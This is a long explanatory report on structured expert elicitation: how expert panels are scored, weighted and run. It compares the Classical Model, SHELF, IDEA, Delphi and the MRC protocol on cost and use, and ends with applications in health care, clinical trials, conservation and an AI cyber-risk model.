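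Information measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with an even spread over a background range. For this range, Nane and Cooke use the shortest interval containing every expert's quantiles and the true answer, made 20% longer. The score is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the expert's distribution gives to bin i and rᵢ is the share of the background range in that bin. The table gives the three experts' scores for the new bridge, and the example assumes that their averages over the old repairs were the same.

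An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times information if their accuracy is above a cut-off, often 5%. The engineer's product is 0.34 and the inspector's is 0.11, while the planner gets no weight because their accuracy is below the cut-off. Accuracy affects the weights more than information does because it varies much more, so an expert can't make up for frequent misses by giving very narrow ranges. Many analysts choose the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the calibration questions, which often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

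The accuracy score doesn't depend on the size of a miss. A repair that runs one week past the inspector's 95% quantile counts the same as one that runs a year past it, whereas the interval score gives the longer overrun a larger penalty. But the accuracy score requires no assumption about the shape of the curve between or beyond the quantiles, and it is unaffected by the choice of units.

### Is weighting by performance worth it?

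Experts differ enough in accuracy to make weighting their judgments attractive. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) scored 6,864 estimates by 530 experts from 49 studies in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*. Only 27% of the experts had a statistical accuracy above 5%, and the main fault was overprecision.

Nane and Cooke compared the combined distributions from nearly the same data. The table gives the median over the 49 studies. The percentage error is the average distance between the combined median and the true value, as a percentage of the true value.

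| Combination | Statistical accuracy | Information | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.29 | 0.49 | 84% |
| Performance weights | 0.39 | 0.71 | 65% |
| Performance weights, optimised | 0.55 | 1.00 | 74% |
| The one expert with the lowest percentage error | 0.02 | 1.85 | 54% |

Optimised weights gave about twice the information of equal weights, which corresponds roughly to a 90% range half as wide. Choosing the expert whose medians were closest to the truth would be a poor way to get ranges, because these experts were usually severely overconfident (last row).

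But the analysts in these comparisons calculated the weights from the same questions they then used to test the result, which makes performance weights look better than they are, especially optimised ones. In a fairer test, the analyst sets the weights with some of the questions and scores the combination on the rest. Rongen and colleagues report that in a 2017 study of this kind by Colson and Cooke, performance weighting made the combined distribution more informative without making it less accurate. Performance weighting therefore loses most of its advantage in accuracy, but it still gives a narrower range that is about as trustworthy, which is useful to a city paying for a ferry by the week.

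Ten questions is also a small sample. In Rongen and colleagues' simulations, a perfectly accurate expert who answers enough questions is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 1. Two such engineers could score 0.9 and 0.1, and one would get nine times the other's weight by luck alone. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Weights can therefore separate the planner from the engineer in the example above, but they do little to distinguish the engineer from the inspector. Most of the benefit of weighting probably comes from leaving out the worst judges.

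The differences between experts are at least partly real. Nane and Cooke randomly shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that no "expert" had a consistent record. In 38 of the 49 studies, the real experts' accuracy scores were more spread out than in the typical shuffle; chance alone would produce this in about half. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) found, in 40 larger panels, that whether the median fell above or below the truth depended more on the question than on the expert, as if the experts in a panel tended to go wrong together. Whether the 90% range contained the truth depended more on the expert. Calibration questions test how well experts' ranges capture the truth, so they measure something on which experts do differ.

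Roger Cooke invented the Classical Model and is an author of most of the large comparisons that favour it. The data are public, so others can check them. Hanea and colleagues also favour performance weights where good calibration questions exist, though they accept that equal weights often do nearly as well. They advise against weighting experts by anything else, such as self-ratings, peer ratings or citation counts.

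The questions also have to resemble the real one. The planner in the example lost all influence because her ranges for ten old repairs were poor, but she was the one who knew about the steel supplier's queue. A calculation cannot use that fact, whereas the SHELF group heard it before agreeing on a distribution.

### Should anyone average single estimates?

The same data show that averaging experts' single estimates can produce very large errors. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2021) compared several kinds of point prediction. Averaging the experts' medians for each question gave a mean error of 1,472 times the true value over 49 studies, according to Cooke's 2025 account. The median of the equally weighted pool gave 3.8 times, and the median of the performance-weighted pool gave 2.2 times.

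The very large first figure comes from a few extreme answers. One very high guess also inflated the IDEA group's first average for starfish density. In Cooke's data, extreme errors are common enough that the average error doesn't stabilize as forecasts are added. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, concludes that analysts should not combine point estimates at all. This evidence suggests that adding experts makes the average of their point estimates less accurate but improves the accuracy of panels that give distributions.

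The contrast is probably smaller than it appears from the numbers. An extreme answer affects a median much less than a mean, so an analyst who took the median of the experts' point estimates instead of their average would avoid much of the damage without eliciting any distributions. Percentage error also exaggerates the contrast, because it becomes very large when the true value is close to zero, and an estimate that is too low can never be off by more than 100%. Even so, the city should not average single numbers from ten engineers without looking at them first.

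### SHELF against the Classical Model

Comparing a discussion with a calculation is harder because the same experts have to go through both. Williams and colleagues did this in March 2019 while planning a clinical trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. Three consultants privately gave distributions for the quantities the trial needed and for ten seed questions, then met for a SHELF discussion and agreed on a distribution for each. Williams and colleagues scored all the results on the seed questions. They calculated the Classical Model's weights for each seed question from the other nine, so that no question affected the weights used to answer it.

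| Distribution | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 2,940 | 48.5 | 0.18 |
| Expert 2 | 27 | 45.9 | 0.19 |
| Expert 3 | 25 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 27 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical Model | 15 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 19 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

SHELF did best on the logarithmic and quadratic scores, which cover the whole distribution. All three ways of combining the experts' judgments beat every individual expert on both scores, although equal weights had a slightly worse median error than Expert 3. The Classical Model had the most accurate medians.

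The agreed distributions also made more sense. For some of the trial's quantities, weighting the experts equally gave a curve with two peaks, which made a success rate of 80% or 100% likely but not one of 90%. Nobody could suggest a medical reason for this pattern, which arose because the experts' separate curves barely overlapped. The SHELF curves had one peak and tended to be narrower than the calculated ones. Williams and colleagues say the narrower curves could reflect what the experts learned from each other, or overconfidence.

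With three experts and ten questions, one different answer could change the ranking. The problem is clearest in the squared errors, which are in the units of each question, so a single large number can dominate the total, as seems to have happened for Expert 1. SHELF also had an advantage because it came second, after the experts had already thought about each question once. A second private round after the discussion, as in the IDEA protocol, would have separated the improvement due to discussion from the improvement due to agreeing on one distribution. On the other hand, the experts had completed the private stage alone in an online app, and some had misunderstood the quantities, which Williams and colleagues think made the session harder than a normal one.

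In their 2021 review, Hanea and colleagues knew of no earlier test of the accuracy of SHELF's agreed distributions, and they called the results very preliminary. They also knew of no well-powered experiment, meaning one with enough experts and questions to detect a realistic difference, that had compared SHELF, IDEA and the Classical Model. Behavioural methods are harder to test than weighted averages, because an analyst can recalculate an average from stored answers but can't rerun a conversation.

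They also say that when experts belong to different schools of thought, the decision maker may learn more from seeing their distributions side by side than from a combined one. The three bridge experts disagree mostly about whether the steel will arrive late, and the city can ask the supplier about that.

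## What do the methods cost in time, training and skilled staff?

The bridge engineer can draw an ellipse in about half a minute. At the Horizon 2035 workshop, which followed SHELF, five experts spent a whole day judging three quantities. If the city's budget for the bridge depends on ten uncertain quantities, such as the repair time, the delivery date of the steel and the weekly price of a ferry, and six experts judge all ten, each expert would need ten minutes with ellipses or more than two days with SHELF.

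### Numbers collected and hours spent

For each quantity, an expert gives two numbers with an ellipse, four with the four-step form, and eight with IDEA, which repeats the same four questions in a second round. In SHELF, each expert privately gives five numbers, and the group then agrees on three. For six experts and ten quantities, the totals are 120 numbers with ellipses, 240 with one round of the four-step form, 480 with IDEA and 330 with SHELF.

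These counts are a poor guide to how long a method takes. SHELF collects fewer numbers than IDEA but takes much longer, because participants spend time explaining and challenging the numbers.

Few studies report how long their experts took, so an estimate in hours has to combine published timings with guesses. For example, Food Standards Australia New Zealand (2024) recommends an opening call for IDEA, but the 45 minutes estimated for that call is a guess.

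| What the expert does | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Draws one ellipse | 35 seconds | Nottingham study: 63 questions in 30 to 40 minutes |
| Reads the instructions for ellipses | 4 minutes | Assumed |
| Reads the instructions for the four-step form | 20 minutes | Assumed |
| Looks up evidence and answers the four questions | 10 minutes per quantity | Assumed |
| Joins IDEA's opening call | 45 minutes | Assumed |
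| Joins IDEA's discussion | 15 minutes for every two quantities | Jiang and colleagues |
| Answers again in IDEA's second round | 5 minutes per quantity | Assumed |
| Reads the dossier and takes SHELF's online course | 2 hours | Assumed |
| Trains, practises and reviews evidence at the SHELF workshop | 3.5 hours | Horizon 2035: "the morning"; length assumed |
| Judges and discusses in SHELF | 65 minutes per quantity | Horizon 2035: three quantities from 14:15; finish at 17:30 assumed |

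All the staff times are assumptions. Writing and checking the questions takes an hour per quantity under every method. Setting up an online form takes two hours, and processing one round of four-step answers takes four hours. For SHELF, staff spend four hours per quantity on the dossier and one hour on the written record. Two staff members attend each call or meeting.

| | Ellipses | Four-step form | IDEA | SHELF |
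|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per expert | 0.2 | 2 | 4.5 | 16.3 |
| Hours for six experts | 1 | 12 | 27 | 98 |
| Staff hours | 12 | 16 | 24 | 89 |
| Total hours | 13 | 28 | 51 | 187 |
| Cost at £60 an hour (assumed) | £800 | £1,700 | £3,100 | £11,200 |

One published figure supports the IDEA estimate. Hanea and colleagues cite advice from Hemming and colleagues that 20 questions a day is a reasonable load. At that rate, ten questions would take half of a seven-hour day, or 3.5 hours. This is close to the table's total of 3.75 hours for the two rounds and the discussion, if the 20-question day includes all three.

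The SHELF total depends mostly on the 65 minutes per quantity. If the group needed only 30 minutes, the total would fall to 140 hours, still nearly three times IDEA's. If it needed two hours, the total would be 260 hours. The higher figure is plausible because O'Hagan warns in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that the group discussion alone can take hours. The Horizon 2035 experts could also reuse arguments, because their three quantities measured the same percentage change in different age groups, whereas steel deliveries and ferry prices have less in common.

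Preparing the dossier takes 40 of SHELF's 89 staff hours, and IDEA's organisers sometimes prepare one too. If the city did so, IDEA's total would rise from 51 hours to 91, plus the time the experts spend reading it.

SHELF costs the city about £8,200 more than IDEA in this example. In the earlier ferry example, the city lost £20,000 on average by wrongly declining the £200,000 extension. SHELF would have to prevent a mistake of that size about four times in ten to cover its extra cost, and the city cannot tell whether it would without a good experiment comparing the two protocols.

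The Classical Model also requires experts to answer calibration questions. If each expert answers ten questions at ten minutes each, the panel spends another ten hours, and staff have to find suitable questions. Hanea and colleagues recommend writing these questions with the help of specialists in the field, who then cannot serve on the panel because they have seen the answers. If a city knows only seven suitable bridge engineers, using one to help write the questions leaves six for the panel.

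### Who can run a session?

These hours exclude the work of finding experts. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, warns in its online guidance that a formal elicitation can easily take months or years, including setting up the study, selecting and training the experts, interviewing them, analysing the answers and writing up the rationales. SHELF would need all six bridge experts together for just over two days, so one expert's holiday could delay the session by weeks. IDEA needs them at the same time only for the opening call and the discussion, about two hours in all.

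Facilitation also takes a particular skill. According to Hanea and colleagues, the facilitator of a Classical Model study only has to understand how the method combines judgements, while IDEA and SHELF need one who can also lead a group discussion. They call the job daunting for a beginner. O'Hagan considers the facilitator's expertise no less important than the experts'. Yet Hanea and colleagues know of no study that measured how much the facilitator affects the result, so nobody can say how much worse a city's results would be with an inexperienced one.

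SHELF's developers give mixed advice on how much training a facilitator needs. According to SHELF's website, an untrained facilitator should be able to run a competent elicitation by following the documentation carefully. O'Hagan, however, writes in his article that the facilitator must be experienced. On his own website he repeats the SHELF site's claim but adds that most people may benefit from formal training, and he, Oakley and colleagues scheduled a four-day course for September 2022. The European Food Safety Authority's 2015 course on running elicitations lasted two working days.

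Training one person for four days would add 28 hours, or 15%, to the city's 187 if the training were used only for this project. An agency that used it for ten elicitations would add under three hours to each. Training therefore suits organisations that elicit judgements routinely, and a city with one bridge to repair would probably do better to hire a facilitator.

According to Hanea and colleagues, the team also needs a decision maker, an analyst, a facilitator and at least one specialist in the field who helps to write the questions but doesn't answer them. One person can fill several roles, but the analyst and facilitator should preferably have no stake in the decision. The project manager who promised the council a reopening date is therefore a bad choice for either role. PBL also wants the interviewer to have a reasonable understanding of the field, whereas SHELF relies mainly on the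 experts for that knowledge.

### How many questions before people tire or leave?

The figure of 20 questions a day is advice based on experience. Other organisers have reported asking many more, and nobody has measured how the number of questions affects the quality of the answers. Organisers suspect that long lists make experts careless and cause some to drop out.

Dropout matters more in a small group. Hanea and colleagues report that averages from fewer than five experts are sensitive to outliers, while each expert beyond twelve adds very little. If each of the city's six experts has a 15% chance of dropping out, independently of the others, the chance that fewer than five remain is 22%. Starting with eight experts lowers it to 2%.

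Hanea and colleagues recommend recruiting a few spare experts for this reason. Two more people add 9 expert hours under IDEA and 33 under SHELF. O'Hagan would invite at most eight experts to a workshop, so SHELF leaves little room for spares. If an expert leaves SHELF halfway, the discussion also loses her arguments. In IDEA, the analyst would still have the expert's first-round answers and could decide whether to keep them.

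### Do people find the ellipse easy?

The ellipse needs little time, training or skilled staff only if respondents can manage without a facilitator. Respondents in the Nottingham study had the page of instructions and three slides about the tasks, and they could ask the experimenter questions before they began. Afterwards they rated the format on paper, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

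| Statement about the ellipse | Average rating | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to use | 4.18 | 0.13 |
| Unnecessarily complex | 2.05 | 0.14 |
| Let me communicate my answer effectively | 4.35 | 0.15 |
| Liked it overall | 4.53 | 0.10 |

All four averages were significantly better than the neutral 3, but the tool's developers paid participants £5 to try it, which may have made the ratings more favourable.

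*Do People Prefer to Give Interval-Valued or Point Estimates and Why?* (Ellerby and Wagner, 2021) compared the ellipse with a visual analogue scale, which records a single point, in a study of 80 people making simple estimates of quantities. The ellipse scored better on ease of use, unnecessary complexity, communication and liking. This makes it unlikely that giving a second bound annoys people or slows them badly, which was the main worry about replacing single points.

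The respondents in both studies were not experts judging quantities in their own field, and none of them rated the four-step form, IDEA or SHELF. An engineer whose answer will affect a budget might find the ellipse too crude and prefer a SHELF session, even though it is tedious, because it lets her explain her reasoning.

*Capturing richer information* presents the ellipse as a substitute for the point scales in everyday surveys, where it records much more information for little or no extra work. The ellipse's developers say they did not design it to compete directly with methods that extract as much as possible about a person's uncertainty but take much more time and training.

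The city might use both methods. If it wants to know how many extra minutes of travel 200 commuters would tolerate during the closure, no facilitator could take them all through SHELF, but having each commuter draw ten ellipses would take about 33 hours of the commuters' time in total and a day or two of staff time. The city might still use SHELF to estimate the repair time, because one wrong distribution there could cost it more than the whole elicitation.

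### A trial session with four analysts

Dstl asked people what they thought of a SHELF-style session. In January 2011, four analysts estimated the shortest road distance between two football grounds, Wembley in London and Old Trafford in Manchester. They gave their private judgements one by one at the facilitator's desk. After they agreed on a group distribution, the facilitator revealed the true distance.

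All four analysts agreed, three of them strongly, that consensus was easy to reach, and all four saw why eliciting distributions is important. Three thought the technique would be relevant and beneficial to their own work, and three said it was clear which values the facilitator wanted, with one neutral response on each question. Their written comments were less favourable. The analysts had generally struggled at first to understand what lower and upper quartiles were, and Dstl concluded that future sessions needed more preparation on this point.

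If analysts in a defence laboratory struggled with quartiles, bridge inspectors probably will too. The analysts' easy consensus is weaker evidence that other groups will agree easily, because they were estimating the distance to Old Trafford, which didn't affect anyone's reputation or budget, and had no conflicting evidence to argue about.

Dstl's report concludes that such elicitations are not time-consuming if organisers are pragmatic about how many quantities they put into one workshop. It also says that SHELF's four methods for a single expert take virtually the same time as a triangular distribution, for which the expert gives only a lowest, a highest and a most likely value. That is plausible for one expert and one quantity, since giving two extra numbers takes a few minutes. It is also consistent with the 187 hours above, because more than half of those go into the workshop and its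 dossier. The trial needed no dossier, and its question required no expertise.

### What does training improve?

Most protocols include training for the experts. According to Hanea and colleagues, the hope is that it will calm their nerves, explain how the analyst will use their answers, motivate them and reveal which biases they are prone to. They add that the guidance is based on good practice, and that nobody has rigorously measured whether training improves experts' judgements or even reduces their apprehension. The studies they cite on training with feedback used undergraduates, and the 1982 study of auditors had no untrained group.

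Organisers also disagree about the practice questions. Some use sport or the weather, so that the experts concentrate on expressing uncertainty instead of arguing about the subject. Others prefer questions from the experts' own field because professionals find them more engaging, a view also found in a 2004 book on dam safety. In SHELF and IDEA, a question from the field can start a long discussion before the elicitation begins. Hanea and colleagues know of no study that compared the two kinds and suggest using both where possible.

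A few practice questions could show an expert that her ranges are too narrow. Suppose the engineer's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time. If she gives 90% ranges for five practice questions and then sees the answers, she has an 81% chance of missing at least twice. A calibrated expert has only an 8% chance, so two or more misses are a fair warning of overprecision.

Quartiles give a weaker warning. If her beliefs follow a normal curve, the same fault means that her 50% ranges contain the truth about 22% of the time. She then has a 70% chance of at most one hit in five questions, compared with 19% for a calibrated expert. SHELF's practice questions use quartiles because the real session does. One or two practice questions can hardly correct an expert's calibration, but they can make her feel more confident in the method, as the Dstl analysts apparently did after one.

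Training has a clearer effect on whether experts understand the question. The misunderstandings in EFSA's email exercise and in Williams and colleagues' online app arose when experts worked without a facilitator beside them. Half an hour with a facilitator could prevent many such mistakes, which is reason enough to train experts even if their ranges stay as narrow as before.

### Fewer quantities, fuller treatment

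The easiest way to shorten a SHELF session is to have the experts assess fewer quantities. O'Hagan describes a procedure for this from EFSA's *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* (2014). The organisers first give every quantity a rough best estimate m and a margin s, so that the value is "likely" to lie between m − s and m + s. They then run their model with every quantity at its best estimate, move one quantity at a time to the ends of its range and see how far the result shifts. The experts assess only the quantities that shift the result substantially. For the others, the organisers use a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s.

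Suppose the city pays £20,000 a week for a ferry and estimates that the repair will take 42 weeks, give or take 12. That uncertainty could raise or lower the total bill by £240,000. Repainting might cost £60,000, give or take £5,000, so its uncertainty hardly matters. If only two of the ten quantities turn out to matter and the rough assessment takes five staff hours, the elicitation takes about 74 hours instead of 187.

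Cutting the number of quantities from ten to two reduces the experts' time by a smaller proportion, because training and reading take the same time regardless of the number of quantities. Each expert spends 6.6 hours on a workshop with one quantity and 1.1 more hours on a second. Once the city has trained the experts, it should add any quantity that might plausibly matter.

A weakness of the screening is that staff set the margins quickly and by themselves. If they are as overprecise as most people, they will give narrow margins to quantities they know little about, and the model will wrongly mark those quantities as unimportant. Doubling every margin and running the model again would catch some of these mistakes and take almost no extra time.

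O'Hagan suggests two more ways to reduce the work. Organisers can run a workshop on the main quantities and later send the same experts, who now know how to answer, a questionnaire on the rest. The Horizon 2035 team did this for its alternative scenarios. Organisers can also reduce the number of quantities by assuming the shape of a curve. For example, to judge how the response to a drug depends on its dose, experts would in principle have to judge every point on the curve, but if they accept a standard S-shaped curve, they only have to judge its two parameters.

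When the stakes are lower, he would accept a single expert or no trained facilitator. He also warns that proper elicitation is not cheap, although collecting equally informative experimental data nearly always costs much more.

### Remote panels and software

IDEA saves the most time compared with SHELF when there are many experts. Hemming and colleagues say that it can run remotely on "a modest budget". Their Great Barrier Reef study randomly divided 76 people into eight groups to judge 14 quantities. With at most eight people per workshop, SHELF would have needed ten workshops for them, or about 27 working days of meetings at Horizon 2035's pace. SHELF's developers could fairly object that an elicitation does not need that many experts.

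Remote sessions remove travel, but the experts still need the same time to think and talk. Food Standards Australia New Zealand considers both face-to-face and remote workshops suitable for IDEA's discussion. Hanea and colleagues know of only a handful of studies that compared the two settings, and think organisers mostly choose between them by intuition and convenience.

Large organisations can also avoid recruiting a new panel for each question by using groups that already exist. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin and colleagues, 2024) describes courses for EFSA's staff and experts that cover the Sheffield, Delphi and Cooke protocols and a semi-formal method. EFSA's standing working groups can use these methods themselves.

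Newer software mostly saves the analyst's time. *elicito* (Bockting and Bürkner, 2025) is a Python package that turns experts' answers into distributions for the parameters of a statistical model. Suppose an analyst models repair time as a function of a bridge's length and needs a distribution for the number of weeks that each extra metre adds. The engineer can't judge that number directly, but she can give quartiles of repair time for a 50-metre bridge and a 200-metre one. The program tries a distribution for the parameters, simulates repair times from it, and adjusts it until the simulated quartiles match hers as closely as possible.

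The questions are easier for the engineer, but she may have to answer more of them. Her answers are usually compatible with many different distributions for the parameters, so Bockting and Bürkner advise running the program several times from different starting points and going through the results with the expert. If she finds some of them implausible, the analyst has to ask her for further judgements.

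## Who uses which method, and why does informal judgement persist?

People who model the costs and benefits of medical treatments often need numbers that no study has measured, so they ask doctors. Cadham and colleagues searched for health modelling studies up to June 2021 that relied on expert judgement. According to Soares and colleagues' summary, 40 studies used structured elicitation, and in another 112 the method was informal or unclear. At least 26% of the 152 were therefore structured, but the true share could be higher because some of the unclear cases may have used structured elicitation without describing it fully.

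Van Hest and colleagues examined 25 company submissions that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) appraised between October 2018 and April 2019. In 23 of them, the companies used expert judgement to inform a total of 173 numbers in their models, or about eight per submission. They collected these judgements through advisory boards, ad hoc conversations and surveys. Only four submissions gave specific detail about the method, such as a questionnaire or a transcript. These figures come from a conference abstract and cover only seven months of appraisals.

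A committee that reads "clinical experts estimated 40%" doesn't know how many experts answered, what question they answered or how sure they were.

Both counts end before much of the guidance for health care could have had an effect. The Medical Research Council (MRC) protocol, described below, dates from 2021, and Oakley, Ren and colleagues' guide for NICE dates from 2025. But in 2024 Soares and colleagues still reported that most published elicitations in health care followed none of five standard protocols, because researchers had adapted one or invented their own.

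### Matching the protocol to the setting

Soares and colleagues wrote their comparison for ISPOR, an international society for health economics research. Besides SHELF, IDEA, the Classical Model and the MRC protocol, it covers the modified Delphi method, in which experts answer alone in several rounds. Between rounds they see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, but they never talk to each other. Organisers traditionally continue until the answers converge, and for single values they have counted anything from 51% to 80% agreement as consensus. EFSA's version avoids the need for consensus by fixing the number of rounds in advance and averaging the final distributions.

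| Protocol | How experts answer | Source of the final distribution | Setting it may suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | Alone, then in discussion | Group agreement | Little evidence exists, as with rare diseases |
| Modified Delphi | Alone, in several rounds | Convergence or an average | Many experts must support the decision |
| Classical Model | Alone | Average weighted by test scores | The decision is whether to fund more research |
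| IDEA | Alone, twice, with discussion between | Average | Many experts must support the decision |
| MRC protocol | Alone | Average with equal weights | Deadlines are short or the list of quantities is long |

Discussion helps most when each expert knows only a little, because they can learn from one another. It is less suitable when the decision is whether to pay for more research, because experts who reach agreement may hide their differences, which makes the final distribution too narrow and further study look less valuable than it is. Soares and colleagues also note that elicitation may not be worth doing when good data already exist, or when the topic is so new that experts can't narrow the range, as with infection rates for a new virus.

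Some of the advice from Soares and colleagues is inconsistent. For decisions that need many supporters, their summary box recommends Delphi or IDEA, but the main text recommends Delphi or SHELF with more than ten experts, although O'Hagan would invite at most eight. For organisations with few resources, the box recommends the MRC protocol or SHELF, but the text recommends the MRC protocol or IDEA on the grounds that they don't rely on interaction, although IDEA includes a discussion. These inconsistencies matter less than they might because the recommendations are reasoned guesses about what will be practical. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that there is little or no empirical evidence for choosing one protocol over another.

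### The MRC protocol

Britain's Medical Research Council protocol sets a default method for eliciting expert judgement in health technology assessment, which decides whether a treatment is worth its price. The default is meant to let a committee compare elicitations from different appraisals. Each expert answers alone, preferably by assigning probability to bins, as with SHELF's roulette counters. The analyst then averages the experts' distributions with equal weights.

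Each of these choices makes the protocol easier for busy doctors who may never take part in another elicitation. Six specialists don't have to be free on the same day. Soares and colleagues think that people with little training in probability find bins more intuitive than quantiles. Weighting experts equally avoids the need for calibration questions, which are hard to write for a new treatment. Free software for the protocol runs in R or in a spreadsheet. When there are many quantities to elicit, Soares and colleagues suggest that experts could give only a range with a stated probability, which is close to a one-step interval response.

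The drawback is that the experts don't talk to each other, so the bridge engineer would never hear about the steel supplier's queue. The protocol recommends face-to-face interviews, where a facilitator can at least catch misunderstandings. Harnan and colleagues gave up that check when they used the protocol remotely, in a pilot for NICE that tested new ways to pay for antibiotics. Analysts may add a group consensus or unequal weights if they can justify them, for instance for a rare disease.

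### Clinical trials

In a Bayesian trial, statisticians start with a prior distribution, which describes what people knew about the treatment beforehand, and update it with the trial's results. If few patients have the disease, the trial will be small and the prior may determine the conclusion.

Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, found 41 publications from 1996 to 2024 that elicited priors for these parameters or described how to do so. More than half used some version of SHELF. This does not show how often trial teams use SHELF, because the review left out publications that described the elicitation too briefly. Teams that don't describe their method may well be using something simpler.

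Teams reported practical reasons for their choice of method. Many preferred interviews in person or by telephone because experts could ask what a question meant. Many used counters and bins because doctors found them intuitive. Teams that collected answers by post, email or online form mostly did so to save time. Lan and colleagues, planning a trial of treatments for infants with bronchiolitis, a lung infection, compromised by running the IDEA protocol in live remote workshops with a standard script. They pooled the final answers with equal weights.

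Twenty-two of the 41 publications reported training the experts, including 12 of the 14 on rare diseases and 10 of the 27 on other conditions. Morgan and colleagues don't explain the gap, but researchers may take more care when the prior will have more influence on the result. Only one publication compared several fitted curves, although SHELF's developers recommend doing so. Morgan and colleagues also found little or no justification for the choice and number of experts. Since SHELF's templates are available, they suspect that many people who run elicitations for trials don't know the methods well.

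### What the American regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on Bayesian trials in January 2026. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* gives expert judgement a small role. It lists "Professional or expert guidelines or consensus opinions" last among possible sources for a prior, after trials, laboratory work and real-world data. Its only discussion of formal elicitation is one short paragraph about how much a new trial should borrow from older data.

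Suppose a company has results from 400 adults and plans a trial with 60 children. With a discounting factor of 0.25, each adult counts as a quarter of a child, so the adult data carry about as much weight as data from 100 children. If a panel of doctors thinks any factor from 0.1 to 0.4 is reasonable, the adult data could count for anywhere from 40 to 160 children. The FDA suggests that formal elicitation may help choose the factor in some cases. It tells companies to consult the agency first about the scope and usefulness of the exercise, and to specify their approach in advance. It names no protocol and cites only a 2006 textbook by O'Hagan and others.

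The FDA's requests about priors in general are more detailed. It asks a company to describe and justify the prior before the trial, list the outside sources it used and those it rejected, show how much the prior influences the result, and repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors. For the repeat analyses, the company could use both ends of the doctors' range of 0.1 to 0.4. But no later event will reveal the right discounting factor, so nobody can calculate a hit rate for the panel.

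The guidance is a draft and would not be binding even when final. In its announcement, the FDA said that Bayesian methods may be especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, where there are few patients to study. Data for a prior are also likely to be scarce in these cases.

Oke (2026), in *Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them*, responds to the FDA's announcement by warning about expert priors. Oke wants companies to justify priors from published research, not from "singular expert opinions", and to test them against actual background data instead of asking experts whether they look realistic. SHELF partly meets this demand, because its dossier gives experts the published evidence. But where no relevant data exist, following Oke's advice means using a prior that assumes very little. The trial then needs more patients, which may not be possible for a rare disease.

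### Food safety and conservation

EFSA's 2014 guidance covers SHELF, the Classical Model and its own Delphi method, so a working group can choose according to the question. *Review of SEE guidelines*, background material for the MRC protocol, compares 16 guidelines on structured expert elicitation (SEE) published between 1990 and 2018. EFSA's Delphi is the only one that recommends remote elicitation, while eight recommend meeting face to face. A likely reason is that a European agency's experts live far apart, though this is an inference. An early EFSA exercise conducted by email showed the risk of eliciting judgements remotely.

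Three of the 16 guidelines are for the nuclear industry and two are for insurers, but none is for decisions about which medicines to fund. The United States Environmental Protection Agency released a white paper for comment in 2009 and never finished the revised version, so people have treated the draft as the guideline ever since. The guidelines also conflict on how to combine experts' answers, with four recommending calculation and two recommending discussion. One of the insurance guidelines and one general guideline accept a minimum and a maximum alone, which is the least informative kind of answer for an analyst.

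In ecology, Choy and colleagues published a guideline in 2009 for turning expert opinion into priors for statistical models, which lets the researcher choose between quantiles, bins and a mixture of the two. IDEA, which came later, suits conservation because large panels can use it remotely and at low cost, as on the Great Barrier Reef. Conservation planners have also used ranges without probabilities. There are no counts of method use in conservation like those for health, so it is unclear whether IDEA is common in the field or only prominent in its literature.

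### An AI risk model built with IDEA

In December 2025, researchers led by SaferAI published a study that tried to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that they relied on experts because there is little data on harm that can be traced to AI. They followed IDEA, citing its use in environmental risk and political science, and used the four-step questions to reduce overconfidence.

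The researchers split an attack into steps and estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the damage. For each quantity, they showed experts about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability. Typically, the experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to build a certain kind of malware if a given task were the hardest its AI model could solve. They answered the four-step questions for each task.

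A risk model with 20 quantities would need 400 numbers in each round, in 100 sets of four. The experts therefore worked through both rounds in their own time, and Murray and colleagues estimate that one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work. To help people new to probability, the team supplied practice exercises and had superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, question the experts' reasons during the discussion.

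Many of the quantities are probabilities. A range for a probability makes sense only if the experts think of it as a success rate, such as how many of 100 similar groups would manage to build the malware. Three of the 16 guidelines, including IDEA's, recommend asking for such frequencies.

In the companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models but could put only one through the two rounds with nine human experts. To get estimates for all nine models, they prompted a language model to play several experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values. The simulated experts were less uncertain than the human ones, especially about more capable AI. Nobody can yet compare either group's ranges with outcomes, so it is unclear which are more accurate. Murray and colleagues advise against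 using the exact numbers for decisions.

The researchers based their starting estimates, which describe attacks without AI, on historical data and asked one specialist to review each model. To test this kind of review, they sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had altered along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. One reviewer and three planted errors are weak evidence, but few users of informal judgement test it at all. The case also shows that teams rarely have to choose between a structured protocol and nothing, since this team knew the protocols well and still used IDEA for only a small part of its work.

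### Why do people still ask informally?

None of the work described here reports asking companies or modellers why they didn't use a protocol. Cost, a shortage of facilitators, the low standing of expert judgement and the lack of a reporting requirement are plausible reasons, but the evidence for each is indirect.

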